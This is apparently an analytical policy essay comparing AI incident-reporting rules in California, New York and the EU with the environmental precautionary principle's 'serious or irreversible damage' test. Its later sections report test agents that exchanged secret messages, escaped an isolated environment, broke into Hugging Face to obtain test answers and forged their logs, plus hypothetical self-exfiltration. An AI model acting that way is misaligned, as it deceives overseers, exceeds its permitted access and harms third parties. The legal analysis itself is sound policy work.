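SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act both included weight theft in a longer list of reportable incidents, and it was reportable before any harm occurred. The two lists were almost identical: a model acting on its own without a user's request; the theft, escape or accidental release of weights; the critical failure of technical or administrative controls; and unauthorized use. SB 1047 counted unauthorized use only if it caused or enabled critical harm. The first RAISE Act also made any known critical harm reportable.

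A condition about risk kept the lists from covering trivial events. In SB 1047 the incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, while in New York it had to provide "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk. New York's wording more clearly covers a case where a model unexpectedly tries to break into a hospital's network and a firewall stops it. The attempt may not have made the world more dangerous, but it is good evidence that the model is more dangerous than its developer thought.

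Under either condition, applying the thresholds meant forecasting the harm a model could do. The theft of a model that could help kill hundreds of people was reportable at once, but the theft of one that could do little beyond writing advertising copy was not. Developers would have had to decide within three days which kind of model had been stolen, and some would have over-reported to be safe. This is a burden, though a modest one if the report is a short statement of what happened.

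A summary of the bill published by the New York State Senate gives the theft of a dangerous model by a malicious actor as an example of a serious incident that companies would have to disclose. The amending law removed the older wording, but a bill in the Minnesota Legislature still uses it, and counts the theft of model weights as an incident whenever it provides demonstrable evidence of increased risk.

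| | SB 1047 as passed (vetoed) | RAISE Act as first signed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a dangerous model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Theft of weights reportable before any injury | Yes, if it increases the risk of critical harm | Yes, if it is evidence of increased risk | No | No |
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | No separate deadline | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
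| Start of the main deadline | Knowledge or reasonable belief | Knowledge or reasonable belief | Discovery | Determination or reasonable belief |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

### What New York kept

Legislators kept parts of the original RAISE Act in their negotiations with Hochul. Her proposal had California's 15-day deadline and, as Route Fifty reported, required a report only when an incident had definitely occurred. The final version keeps the original 72-hour deadline, which also starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

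The reasonable-belief standard helps when the facts are uncertain. If a hospital tells a developer that a patient has died and that a stolen copy of its model was probably involved, the developer must report within three days of forming a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred, without waiting for proof. The standard does not require a report of a theft that has hurt nobody, because that theft is not a critical safety incident. New York will receive reports of the same events sooner than California.

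The other addition is an office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by developer fees. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the office receives the reports and can issue regulations, which may add reporting or publication requirements. It could perhaps use this power to ask about thefts that haven't yet caused injury, though companies would argue that it can't widen a definition the legislature chose to narrow. The framework duty is also worded more firmly than California's. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California's statute says "approaches".

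### Liability to victims

Neither state's law creates a new way for victims to claim compensation. The RAISE Act expressly gives them no right to sue under it, and SB 53 leaves enforcement of its penalties to the Attorney General and preserves existing rights and remedies. The family of someone killed with a model's help would have to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability law, and the number of other victims wouldn't affect their right to sue.

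A legislature could instead use the same numbers to limit what developers owe after a disaster. Suppose a state barred claims over any incident with more than 50 casualties if the developer had published a safety framework. The families of 49 victims could sue for full damages, but the families of 51 could not sue at all. Supporters could argue that no insurer will cover a loss that large. But the developer would then face less liability for a catastrophe than for a smaller accident. The American nuclear rule on extraordinary occurrences, described earlier, has the reverse effect, because companies can lose some of their defences after a large accident.

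### Enforcement and the first state reports

California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General to produce one on whistleblower reports, both starting January 1, 2027. The Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on who should fall under the law by the same date. New York's office doesn't have to report until January 2028.

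Until then the public has few ways to find out whether any company has filed a report. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, although officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state bodies. A lawsuit by the Attorney General would ordinarily be public. The annual reports will contain only anonymized and aggregated information, and with so few frontier developers it may be hard to describe a single incident without revealing which company was involved.

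Federal action could also change these duties. President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). SB 53 yields to any federal law that preempts it. It also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with federal reporting rules that are at least as strict, even if those rules don't require reports to California.

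If California's first report shows no incidents, someone may still have stolen a frontier model without yet injuring anyone.

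## What does "serious or irreversible damage" require in environmental law?

The phrase "serious or irreversible damage" belongs to the precautionary principle, which lets governments act against an environmental danger before scientists have proved that it is real. West German legislators wrote an early version into clean-air law in the 1970s, and by 1992 governments had put the principle into many treaties and declarations. The usual versions set no numerical threshold, so a council, minister or judge has to consider what kind of damage a project threatens and how much is known about the danger.

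### Principle 15 and the climate convention

Most later laws follow Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), under which states should apply a precautionary approach widely, "according to their capabilities". Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

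Suppose a factory wants to discharge a new solvent into a lake. Laboratory studies suggest that the solvent might wipe out the lake's mussels, but no field study has confirmed this. The possible loss of the mussels is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Under Principle 15, the environment minister may not use the scientific uncertainty as a reason to allow the discharge, but she may still allow it for other reasons, such as a filter costing too much for the good it would do.

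Article 3(3) of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, from the same year, has almost the same sentence, with two differences. First, Rio calls on states to apply a precautionary approach, while the convention more specifically provides that its parties "should take precautionary measures" against the causes of climate change and should also reduce its effects. Second, Rio's rule against using scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay covers only cost-effective measures, so a government can argue that the rule doesn't apply to an expensive one. The convention applies the rule to precautionary measures in general and adds that climate policies should be cost-effective, to secure global benefits at the lowest possible cost. Read literally, this means that a government that finds one policy too expensive should look for a cheaper one instead of waiting.

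Australian governments adopted the precautionary principle in an agreement of 1 May 1992, a month before the Rio conference, and their version doesn't include the term "cost-effective". Instead, decision-makers are to be guided by careful evaluation to avoid serious or irreversible damage "wherever practicable" and by an assessment of the "risk-weighted consequences" of the options. Cost still matters, because a measure can be too expensive to be practicable.

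### "Or", "and" and "long-lasting"

Legislators have made seemingly small changes to the damage condition. Australia's main federal environmental statute, the Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act 1999 (the EPBC Act), keeps Rio's wording, "serious or irreversible". Article 5 of France's Charter for the Environment, which has had constitutional force since 2005, applies to damage that could affect the environment in a "serious and irreversible" way. The European Union's 2024 directive on environmental crime treats certain offences as more serious if they destroy an important ecosystem or cause widespread and substantial damage that is "irreversible or long-lasting".

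Three invented events show the effect of each wording. In the European column, the damage has already happened and the conduct behind it was criminal anyway.

| Event | "Serious or irreversible" (Rio, EPBC Act) | "Serious and irreversible" (France) | Widespread, substantial, and "irreversible or long-lasting" (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spill kills most of the fish in a long river, and stocks recover in two years | Yes, as serious | No | Probably not, because the damage is too short |
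| A quarry destroys the only cave where a species of beetle lives | Yes, as irreversible | Only if the loss also counts as serious | Not as widespread damage, but perhaps as the destruction of a valuable ecosystem |
| A leak makes a region's groundwater undrinkable for 90 years | Yes, as serious | Only if 90 years counts as irreversible | Yes |

The French "and" makes the test narrower than Rio's, but the duty is stronger. Once the condition is met, public authorities must assess the risk and adopt proportionate provisional measures. Perhaps the drafters wanted a stricter condition because it would trigger a constitutional duty.

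The word "long-lasting" in the European directive makes damage easier to prove. A prosecutor would struggle to show that nobody will ever be able to clean the groundwater, since someone may later invent a better method. Showing that the pollution will last for decades is much easier. The directive's test also applies to damage that somebody has already caused, so it isn't a precautionary rule, although it uses precautionary vocabulary.

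Lawyers easily mix up "or" and "and" in this test. *A cautious approach to the precautionary principle* (2023), a note by the Australian law firm Maddocks, quotes the EPBC Act correctly and then twice describes its condition as "serious and irreversible" damage. In most disputes the slip would make no difference, since a project that threatens permanent harm usually threatens serious harm too. It would matter a great deal where the threatened damage is only serious or only irreversible.

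### Two antennas on a club roof

The leading Australian case on the wording concerned mobile phone antennas. The telephone company Telstra wanted to improve poor coverage in Cheltenham, a suburb in the north-west of Sydney, by putting two panel antennas on the roof of the local recreation club, with the club's agreement. Many residents feared that the electromagnetic energy would damage their health, and Hornsby Shire Council refused permission against the advice of its own officers. Telstra appealed to the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, which decides such appeals in the council's place, so in March 2006 the Chief Judge, Brian Preston, had to decide whether the antennas should go up.

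The planning statute didn't mention precaution, but Preston held that its reference to "the public interest" included the principles of sustainable development, and therefore the precautionary principle (Bateman and Cashmere, 2006, *Getting connected with the precautionary principle*). He then set out the precautionary principle in more detail than any Australian judge had before. *The Judicial Development of the Precautionary Principle* (Preston, 2017), his later account for officials who regulate firefighting foam, is partly a defence of his own judgment.

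Preston held that the principle applies only if two conditions are both met: a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, and scientific uncertainty about that damage. The damage need not have happened. To judge whether the threatened damage is bad enough, a court considers:

- the area under threat, from a single locality to several countries
- the size of the possible impacts on nature and on people
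- the value that people place on the threatened environment
- when the impacts would come and how long they would last
- how complex the impacts are and how they connect with one another
- whether anyone could manage the impacts, by means that are available and acceptable
- how worried the public is, and whether the worry has a rational or scientific basis
- whether anyone could reverse the impacts and, if so, how soon, with what difficulty and at what expense

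Scientists are never fully certain, so every project would meet the uncertainty condition if it were read literally. Preston therefore said that the uncertainty must be "considerable", and that the worse the possible damage, the less firm the evidence of it has to be. The danger must still be scientifically plausible, a standard he took from the legal scholar Nicolas de Sadeleer. A theoretical risk can qualify if the hypothesis behind it is rigorous and part of the scientific community supports it, even a minority.

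The precautionary principle is for dangers that are more than a guess but less than certain. If engineers know that a corroded tank will leak into a river next spring, ordinary prevention covers the case.

Telstra's antennas were far from that middle ground. After hearing from Telstra's expert and a court-appointed expert, the court accepted that the energy from the antennas "would not conceivably cause any adverse biological health effect". The emissions were also well below the limits in the relevant safety standard. The council relied mainly on the residents, who weren't experts and wanted the court to apply the principle whether or not the antennas met the standard. Preston found no evidence of a threat of serious or irreversible damage, so the principle didn't apply and he didn't need to consider uncertainty any further. He gave the residents' fears little weight because they had no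 reasonable basis in evidence. He upheld the appeal and allowed the antennas with conditions, according to a case summary from UNEP, the UN's environment agency.

### What happens when both conditions are met

Telstra won because Preston found no threat of serious or irreversible damage, so his account of what the law requires when there is such a threat wasn't strictly necessary to his decision. Other courts adopted it anyway. In 2010 Justice Osborn of the Supreme Court of Victoria used it in *Environment East Gippsland v VicForests*, a dispute over the logging of four areas of old-growth forest.

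The main consequence of meeting both conditions is that the burden of proof shifts. Suppose a company wants to dig a quarry beside a wetland that is the only home of a rare frog, and hydrologists disagree about whether the digging would drain it. Normally, opponents of the quarry would have to prove that it would. Once both conditions are met, the decision-maker assumes that the wetland will drain unless the company shows that the danger is negligible, though the company doesn't have to prove that there is no risk. Preston's reason is that proof may arrive only after the damage is done or when changing course would be very expensive.

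The assumption covers only environmental damage, which the decision-maker then weighs with everything else, including jobs and housing. The principle does not give the damage overriding weight. A judge could assume that the frog will die out and still approve the quarry, at least if no other law protects the frog.

Precautions must also be proportionate to the threat, and Preston considers a zero-risk standard inappropriate. Larger and more uncertain threats justify stronger precautions, and decision-makers must reasonably balance a measure's cost against its benefit. According to Osborn's summary, Preston also held that ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't easily capture proportionality, which is fair because such an analysis depends on probabilities that nobody knows.

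Courts have often allowed projects to go ahead in stages, an approach known as adaptive management. The operator monitors the effects against set goals and changes its methods if the results are bad. The New South Wales court has accepted this approach for a pearl farm and for a limestone quarry that might have harmed tiny animals living in the groundwater. But in 1993 the same court refused a licence for road-building that would have killed Giant Burrowing Frogs, because scientists knew too little about the species. The judge added that better information might justify a licence later.

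Adaptive management works only if the operator can still change course after seeing the monitoring results, so it is of little use when the first step does permanent damage. In a 2014 case about salmon farms, New Zealand's Supreme Court listed likely irreversible damage among the circumstances in which a court might prohibit an activity outright. A finding that damage would be permanent therefore affects both whether the precautionary principle applies and how strict the precaution should be. The judges mostly didn't need to discuss the economic and ethical reasons for treating permanent losses differently.

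### Factors instead of numbers

Preston gave the eight factors no figures or fixed weights. For irreversibility, he asks how soon and at what expense someone could undo the damage, but he leaves each court to set the limits. Two judges could therefore disagree about whether damage to a seagrass meadow is irreversible if the meadow would take forty years to grow back.

Using one list of factors for both "serious" and "irreversible" also makes the "or" between them less clear. Reversibility is one of eight factors, so a court that weighs them all together might decide that a permanent loss is too small and too local to qualify. That is hard to reconcile with the text, which makes irreversible damage enough by itself. It may still be the only workable reading, since almost all construction permanently destroys something. The reported cases don't settle the point, because the permanent losses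 in them tend to be large. For example, when a Victorian tribunal refused to allow more pumping from an aquifer in 2010, it described the threat as "both serious and potentially irreversible".

The factors cover harms that SB 53's thresholds leave out, such as the extinction of a fish with no commercial value. A court using Preston's list can consider the value people place on the fish's river and the permanence of the extinction. The damage also doesn't have to come from a single incident. Preston's threats include the cumulative effects of repeated actions, so damage that builds up over years can count. In November 2006 the same court, the New South Wales Land and Environment Court, considered the greenhouse gases of one proposed coal mine in *Gray v Minister for Planning and Others*. The headnote refers to "possibly permanent climatic change", which no single mine could cause by itself.

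Because the test is this flexible, a company can't use the list to determine in advance whether a court will find damage serious. A factory owner can roughly estimate whether an explosion would cause $1 billion in damage, but no similar calculation exists for seriousness.

### The complaint that the test is vague

This complaint is old, and judges have made it too. Paul Stein, who decided the frog case, said in 1999 that turning the "rhetoric" of the principle into something usable was a challenge for the coming decade. Preston acknowledges the criticism that such principles work better as political aspirations than as legal standards.

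In *The precautionary principle, the coast and Temwood Holdings*, the Tasmanian judge Estcourt (2014) examines decisions about building near the sea, where the danger is rising water. He finds Tasmania's coastal policy vague because it repeats the precautionary principle and adds little beyond requiring proposals to include strategies to avoid harm. He writes that even after Telstra, tribunals have little guidance on what precautions are proportionate. He still concludes that Australian courts have been flexible enough to cope, though he would like more specific guidelines.

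Victoria's planning policy requires planners to apply the precautionary principle and to plan for a sea-level rise of at least 0.8 metres by 2100. The fixed figure means developers and tribunals don't have to argue about sea levels in every case, but it doesn't replace the principle. A tribunal refused eight dwellings in the town of Lakes Entrance even though the developer had raised the floors above the projected water level, because the residents' road, sewers and power supply would still have flooded.

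According to Preston, the legal scholar Jacqueline Peel makes the opposite criticism, that judges have made the principle too rigid. She argues that treating the threat and the uncertainty as separate hurdles assumes both are measurable and pushes aside whatever science can't quantify, and that insisting on scientific plausibility excludes dangers a community might reasonably want to guard against. She also thinks that assuming the worst once both hurdles are cleared is too stark, and that decision-makers should instead compare the risks of the available options.

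Preston replies that the statute begins with "if there are threats", so a threat must be a condition for applying the principle. He adds that without a plausibility requirement anyone could block a development by alleging a danger, and that precautions can themselves do harm. He is probably right about the text. Peel's worry is harder to dismiss for a new technology, because evidence about a new danger is thin at first, and the principle was meant for dangers at that early stage. De Sadeleer's standard partly answers her worry because it accepts a rigorous hypothesis with minority support, but it wouldn't help with a danger that no researcher has yet studied.

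Courts use the test to decide cases, which is the best reply to the charge that it is vague. Osborn reduced Preston's analysis to five questions that a planning officer with no legal training could work through: whether there is a real threat of serious or irreversible damage, whether material scientific uncertainty surrounds it, whether the developer has shown the threat to be negligible, whether adaptive management could deal with it, and whether the proposed precaution is proportionate.

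Courts have also used the test to get better evidence. In one Victorian case, a tribunal member who lacked information about a coastal subdivision at Waratah Bay told the applicant to commission a study of the hazards or lose the permit. The resulting expert evidence showed that, without protective works, the dune and the road would be gone and the site would be under the sea by 2100. The tribunal refused the permit.

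Courts don't always agree on what "threat" means. A South Australian court has taken it to mean a likelihood or probability of damage, while Osborn took it to cover any risk that isn't far-fetched or fanciful, however unlikely. A one-in-a-thousand chance of poisoning an aquifer might therefore be a threat in Victoria but not in South Australia.

More than thirty years after Australian governments adopted the wording, federal judges disagreed in a 2023 appeal about whether it applies to approvals, the decisions for which people most often invoke it. Opponents of a ring road near Bunbury in Western Australia argued that the decision-maker had applied the principle to only one of several protected species. All three judges dismissed the appeal, but for different reasons. Jackson and Kennett focused on the word "postponing". They reasoned that approving a road doesn't postpone a protective measure,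 so the principle has no direct application to an approval, and the decision-maker need only bear it in mind and reason consistently with it. Feutrill saw "no real difficulty" in applying it to approvals in the usual way. Maddocks describes Jackson and Kennett's joint judgment as a departure from common practice.

The test's vagueness is a drawback, but critics are wrong to call it unusable. Courts have given "serious or irreversible" a workable meaning case by case, though this took decades and many disputes.

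### Deciding under uncertainty and reporting on risk

The environmental test and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk serve different purposes. In Telstra, a judge had to decide whether to allow the antennas, and he applied the precautionary principle to uncertain evidence in making that decision. Under SB 53, no public authority decides whether a model may be released. Large developers decide that themselves, and the law's numerical thresholds determine which risks they must describe in their frameworks and summaries.

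Suppose a company's tests leave it unsure whether a new model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and some biologists think it could. If a regulator had to approve the release under Preston's approach, it would assume the model could do this until the company showed the risk to be negligible. On that assumption, it might allow a limited release with monitoring, or refuse. Under SB 53, the company judges the risk itself, and nobody has to resolve the doubt in favour of safety.

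Replacing "more than 50 deaths" with "serious or irreversible damage" in SB 53 would therefore change what companies write about but not their freedom to release a model. SB 1047, by contrast, had a dollar threshold but also banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk, which is much closer to what the precautionary principle does. Even then, the Attorney General would have had to persuade a court that the risk was unreasonable, whereas Preston's approach requires the developer to show that a plausible threat is negligible.

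## Which events does each test catch or miss?

Under SB 53, whether a large developer must deal with a dangerous event beforehand as a foreseeable risk is a separate question from whether it must report the event once it has happened. Eight events show that one duty can apply without the other. Two are real: the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the company Hugging Face in July 2026, and the spread of psychological harm and fake sexual images among very large numbers of people. The other six are hypothetical.

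The "serious or irreversible damage" test must be adapted before it can be applied to these events. Rio's wording concerns the environment, so the damage has to include harm to people and property. The scientific uncertainty becomes uncertainty about what a model can do, or what people will do with it. "Irreversible" also needs a time limit and a cost limit. For example, damage could count as irreversible if nobody could undo it within ten years for $1 billion. Like Preston's version, the adapted test applies to threats, which makes it closer to SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk than to its reporting duty.

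### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in a supposedly isolated environment. The models ran as agents, programs that use a model and software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving one another secret messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face thinks the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. It found that they had accessed five customer datasets and reported no other effect on what its customers use.

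At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He was plainly right about most of the four kinds of incident covered by the reporting duty. No one had stolen OpenAI's weights, the agents' escape caused no known casualties, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion.

The deception clause is harder to apply, partly because it excludes tests designed to elicit the deception. METR, a research nonprofit that investigated the attack, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs during a hacking test. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply because the test wasn't designed to elicit forged logs. Snow spoke before METR published its findings in late August, so he may not have known about the logs. Engineers could still honestly disagree about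 whether the forgery showed materially increased catastrophic risk, which the clause also requires.

The question about foreseeable risk is easier. The agents had carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. Both are on SB 53's list, and the incident fell short only in the scale of the harm. If 700 agents can break into another company to cheat on a test, a developer can foresee that a similar group might break into a hospital network or a bank. A large developer should therefore treat such attacks as a catastrophic risk in its framework and in the summaries about internal use that it sends to the state.

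Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The break-in wasn't a critical harm, since it caused neither mass casualties nor $500 million of damage. But the bill also required developers to report certain incidents even if no one was hurt, including models acting on their own and failures of a developer's controls, so OpenAI would have had to report the attack if it increased the risk of critical harm. Wiener is probably right about reporting, as long as the models were large and expensive enough for the bill to apply. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI says the bill's audits and other duties could also have helped prevent such incidents, which is much harder to judge.

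Nobody can make the five datasets secret again, so that loss is irreversible, but a court using Preston's factors would probably find it too small to count under the environmental wording. The threat of a worse attack is more likely to meet the test, because there is now good evidence for it and nobody knows how likely it is. If OpenAI needed permission to repeat the experiment, it would first have to show that the danger of another escape was negligible.

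### Why Europe received a report

OpenAI did report the attack to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Whether it had to is the subject of LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. (LawAI is the short name of the Institute for Law & AI.)

The Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents". The drafters defined that term before they added rules on models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, certain disruptions of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI thinks the attack could plausibly count only as harm to property. But "property" here seems to mean physical objects, and the agents broke nothing physical, so on the literal wording OpenAI had no duty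 to report.

The Commission reads the Act more broadly. Its guidelines for model providers and the voluntary Code of Practice that OpenAI signed both count "serious cybersecurity breaches" as serious incidents. The guidelines give the example of a model that copies its own weights out of a secure environment, and LawAI infers from this that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. Neither document binds a court, but LawAI finds the Commission's reading persuasive because the duty is meant to give regulators information that only the companies have.

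The Act may also not have applied to the models at all. It covers models on the EU market, and OpenAI says that the internal model mainly responsible was "not intended for public release". But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released Sol to the public on July 9, during the incident. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the attack within the Act and that a useful report then had to include the internal model. If only internal models had taken part, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report.

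OpenAI didn't tell the AI Office about an earlier incident, in May, when its agents flooded a software package registry for the Ruby programming language. LawAI suggests that providers may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly. One unreported incident is weak evidence of that, although the law is unclear.

### California's lawsuit and the proposed repairs

On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, which concerns harm to a community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim requires a minimum death toll or dollar loss. The state seeks court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each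 violation. No court has ruled yet. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. IBTimes UK adds that the 80 cases aren't confirmed cyberattacks. If the figures are right, more than 50 losses of control were not publicly disclosed. SB 53 required a report only if a loss of control caused an injury or met the narrow test for deception, so a state that relied on its own reporting law would have learned very little about how often this happens.

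Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop new AI safety regulations, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. An executive order also called for a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would cover losses of control. LawAI responded with amendments that would make four events reportable as soon as they occur, whether or not harm results: the theft of unreleased weights, a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack, and damage to critical infrastructure. LawAI prefers observable events because a judgement that catastrophic risk has increased is one a developer "cannot make with confidence."

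LawAI would also extend the reporting duty to all of a frontier developer's foundation models. SB 53 requires reports only about frontier models, and public data don't show whether OpenAI used more than 10^26 operations to train the internal model mainly responsible for the break-in. If it used fewer, the attack might have fallen outside the law even with a much wider definition of an incident.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced an expert panel's recommendations on November 18, including wider incident reporting and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. The panel also recommended cutting the deadline for reports from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. These are proposals for the legislature, so they don't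 change what SB 53 covers now.

### Stolen, escaped and published models

Suppose thieves copy the weights of a frontier model that could help an amateur make a pathogen, according to its developer's tests. As far as anyone knows, the theft has hurt nobody.

SB 53 covers the risk of model theft in advance. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a developer's "storage" of a model, and a thief who killed more than 50 people with the model's expert help would cause one of the kinds of incident it lists. A large developer's framework therefore has to address theft, even though a theft isn't reportable until it injures someone. SB 1047 would have required a report even if no one had been injured, because the theft of such a model clearly increases the risk of critical harm.

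The theft also meets the adapted environmental test, more easily as a threat of serious damage than as irreversible damage, because losing control of a file isn't damage in itself. The theft of a harmless model would be just as permanent but wouldn't meet the test. Even for the dangerous model, the test is more useful before the theft than after it. A regulator could have required stronger security while the developer still had the only copy. Afterwards, the regulator has no project left to refuse and can only take precautions such as warning public health agencies.

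In the next case, a model evades its developer's control and copies itself to outside servers, again without hurting anyone. The foreseeable risk counts under SB 53 if the escaped model could do enough damage. Because nobody was injured, though, the developer must report the escape itself only if it fits the clause on deception. An escape in which the model forged its logs could fit that clause, but an equally dangerous model's escape through a badly configured firewall would not. SB 1047 would have required the developer to report either escape if it increased the risk of critical harm.

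Engineers might find and delete every copy within a week, in which case the loss of control would be real but temporary. Or they might delete every copy they know about but be unable to say whether others exist. The environmental rule on the burden of proof would help in the second case, because an official would assume that a copy had survived until the developer showed that the chance was negligible.

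Under SB 53, whether a developer must report an attack can depend on how the attacker got the model's weights. Suppose a developer tests a model, finds nothing alarming and publishes the weights. Eight months later, biologists discover that the model gives serious help with a biological weapon. The developer doesn't have to report that discovery. If a terrorist then uses the model, the developer must report the attack only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, because the terrorist didn't need unauthorized access to get the weights. If he had used stolen weights, a single injury would have been enough to require a report.

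Whether SB 53 covered the risk in advance depends on what the developer could have foreseen at release. Under SB 1047, the similar question would have been whether the developer took reasonable care in testing the model and adding safeguards. Neither law could have done much after the discovery, since SB 1047's shutdown duty didn't extend to copies outside the developer's control.

The environmental test would have been most useful at the moment of release. If some biologists already had a rigorous argument that the model might be dangerous, the company would have had to show that the danger was negligible. Releasing the weights to see what happened wouldn't have been an acceptable precaution, because published weights can't be recalled. A regulator could instead have limited access to the company's own interface for the first year, and the discovery in the eighth month would have come in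 time. Such restrictions would also delay the release of many harmless models. If no biologist had suspected anything, this test would have missed the danger too.

### A costly outage that engineers repair

Suppose a failure at a cloud computing company takes shops and airlines offline for a week before engineers restore everything. Nobody is hurt, but the failure costs $1.2 billion, of which $150 million is for ruined equipment and lost records and the rest is lost business.

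If an employee caused the failure by installing faulty code that a model had written, the outage isn't on SB 53's list. If a model caused it by launching a cyberattack without human oversight, that cause is on the list, but the losses exceed $1 billion only if lost business counts as lost property. A developer planning ahead doesn't have to settle that question, since an unsupervised attack on a large cloud company could easily do more than $1 billion of damage on any definition.

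SB 1047's $500 million threshold wasn't limited to property, so an attack by the model would probably have counted as a critical harm. The faulty code would have counted only under the clause on harms of comparable severity.

The outage is probably serious under the environmental wording, although its short duration and easy repair would count against that. It certainly isn't irreversible, so a law that covered only irreversible damage would miss an event that most legislators would want to know about.

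### Fifty-one deaths and forty

Suppose two extremists each get expert help from a frontier model to make a nerve agent. One kills 51 people, and the other kills 40 without badly hurting anyone else.

Suppose a model gives the same help in two nerve agent attacks, one that kills 51 people and one that kills 40. Before the attacks, SB 53 treats them alike, because a developer who can foresee a nerve agent attack can foresee one that kills more than 50 people. Afterwards, the developer must report the first attack but not the second, unless the second also seriously injured at least 11 other people, which would take it over the threshold. In practice, it probably would. Both attacks would surely have been "mass casualties" under SB 1047, so that law's vagueness does no harm in this case.

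Both are serious and irreversible, so they also meet the environmental test. But a single death is irreversible too. If either word is enough, the test also covers a delivery robot that knocks down and kills one pedestrian, and every other fatal accident involving a model. Judges in environmental cases seem to avoid this sort of result by weighing the size of a loss along with its permanence. An AI statute would need to explicitly direct judges to do the same.

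### A species that nobody owns

Suppose someone uses a model to engineer a disease that wipes out a species of wild frog but is harmless to people. As with the fish that had no commercial value, neither of SB 53's thresholds is met, so the law doesn't cover the risk in advance or require a report afterwards. SB 1047 might have covered it through the comparable-severity clause, but only if a judge found the frog's extinction as grave as a mass-casualty attack.

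The gap may be smaller in practice, because a model that can help someone design a disease for frogs can perhaps also help with human diseases, which a developer has to assess. But the developer would be looking for danger to people and might see no reason to mention the risk to frogs.

This is the only event that the environmental wording covers without adaptation, and an extinction would ordinarily meet the test. But if a zoo had a healthy breeding colony and could restock the wild within ten years, the damage would not be irreversible under the definition used here, although a court might still find it serious.

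### Small harms to very many people

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for two harms of this kind. Thousands of people used Grok, xAI's model, to make sexualized images of real people, including children, without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 images an hour. OpenAI disclosed that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Many of them may have been ill before they used ChatGPT, so the figure isn't a count of people it harmed.

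SB 53 misses both harms, and neither arises from a single incident. Distress may not count as serious injury, though a psychotic episode that puts someone in hospital might. The models made the images at users' request, so this wasn't conduct without human oversight, and a chatbot that encourages a delusion hasn't committed any of the four listed crimes. The law therefore doesn't require developers to address these risks in their frameworks or report them. SB 1047's definition fits little better, though a lawyer could have argued that the harms fell under its comparable-severity clause.

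The "serious or irreversible damage" test suits harms such as chatbot-related suicides and images spread online better than the thresholds do, because Preston's version includes cumulative effects. These harms can also be irreversible, since such images are often impossible to remove and some people who become suicidal die. Under the test, governments may not use doubt about how far chatbots cause mental illness as an excuse for delay. But any company would struggle to show that the danger to hundreds of millions of users was negligible. The decision would therefore depend on which precautions were proportionate, and the test gives little guidance on that.

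The table shows which events each test catches. "Yes" in the last column means that the event, or the threat of it, would meet the adapted environmental test.

| Event | Critical harm under SB 1047? | Foreseeable risk covered by SB 53? | Reportable under SB 53 once it happens? | Serious or irreversible damage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face (real) | No, but probably reportable | Yes, because a similar attack could do far more damage | No, according to the state; the deception clause is arguable | Yes for the threat of a worse attack, probably not for the damage done |
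| Thieves take a dangerous model's weights, no known injury (hypothetical) | No, but reportable | Yes | No | Yes, as a threat of serious damage |
| A model escapes and copies itself, no injury (hypothetical) | No, but reportable if it increased the risk of critical harm | Yes, if the model could do enough damage | Only if it deceived its developer in a way that shows increased risk | Yes, if the model is dangerous |
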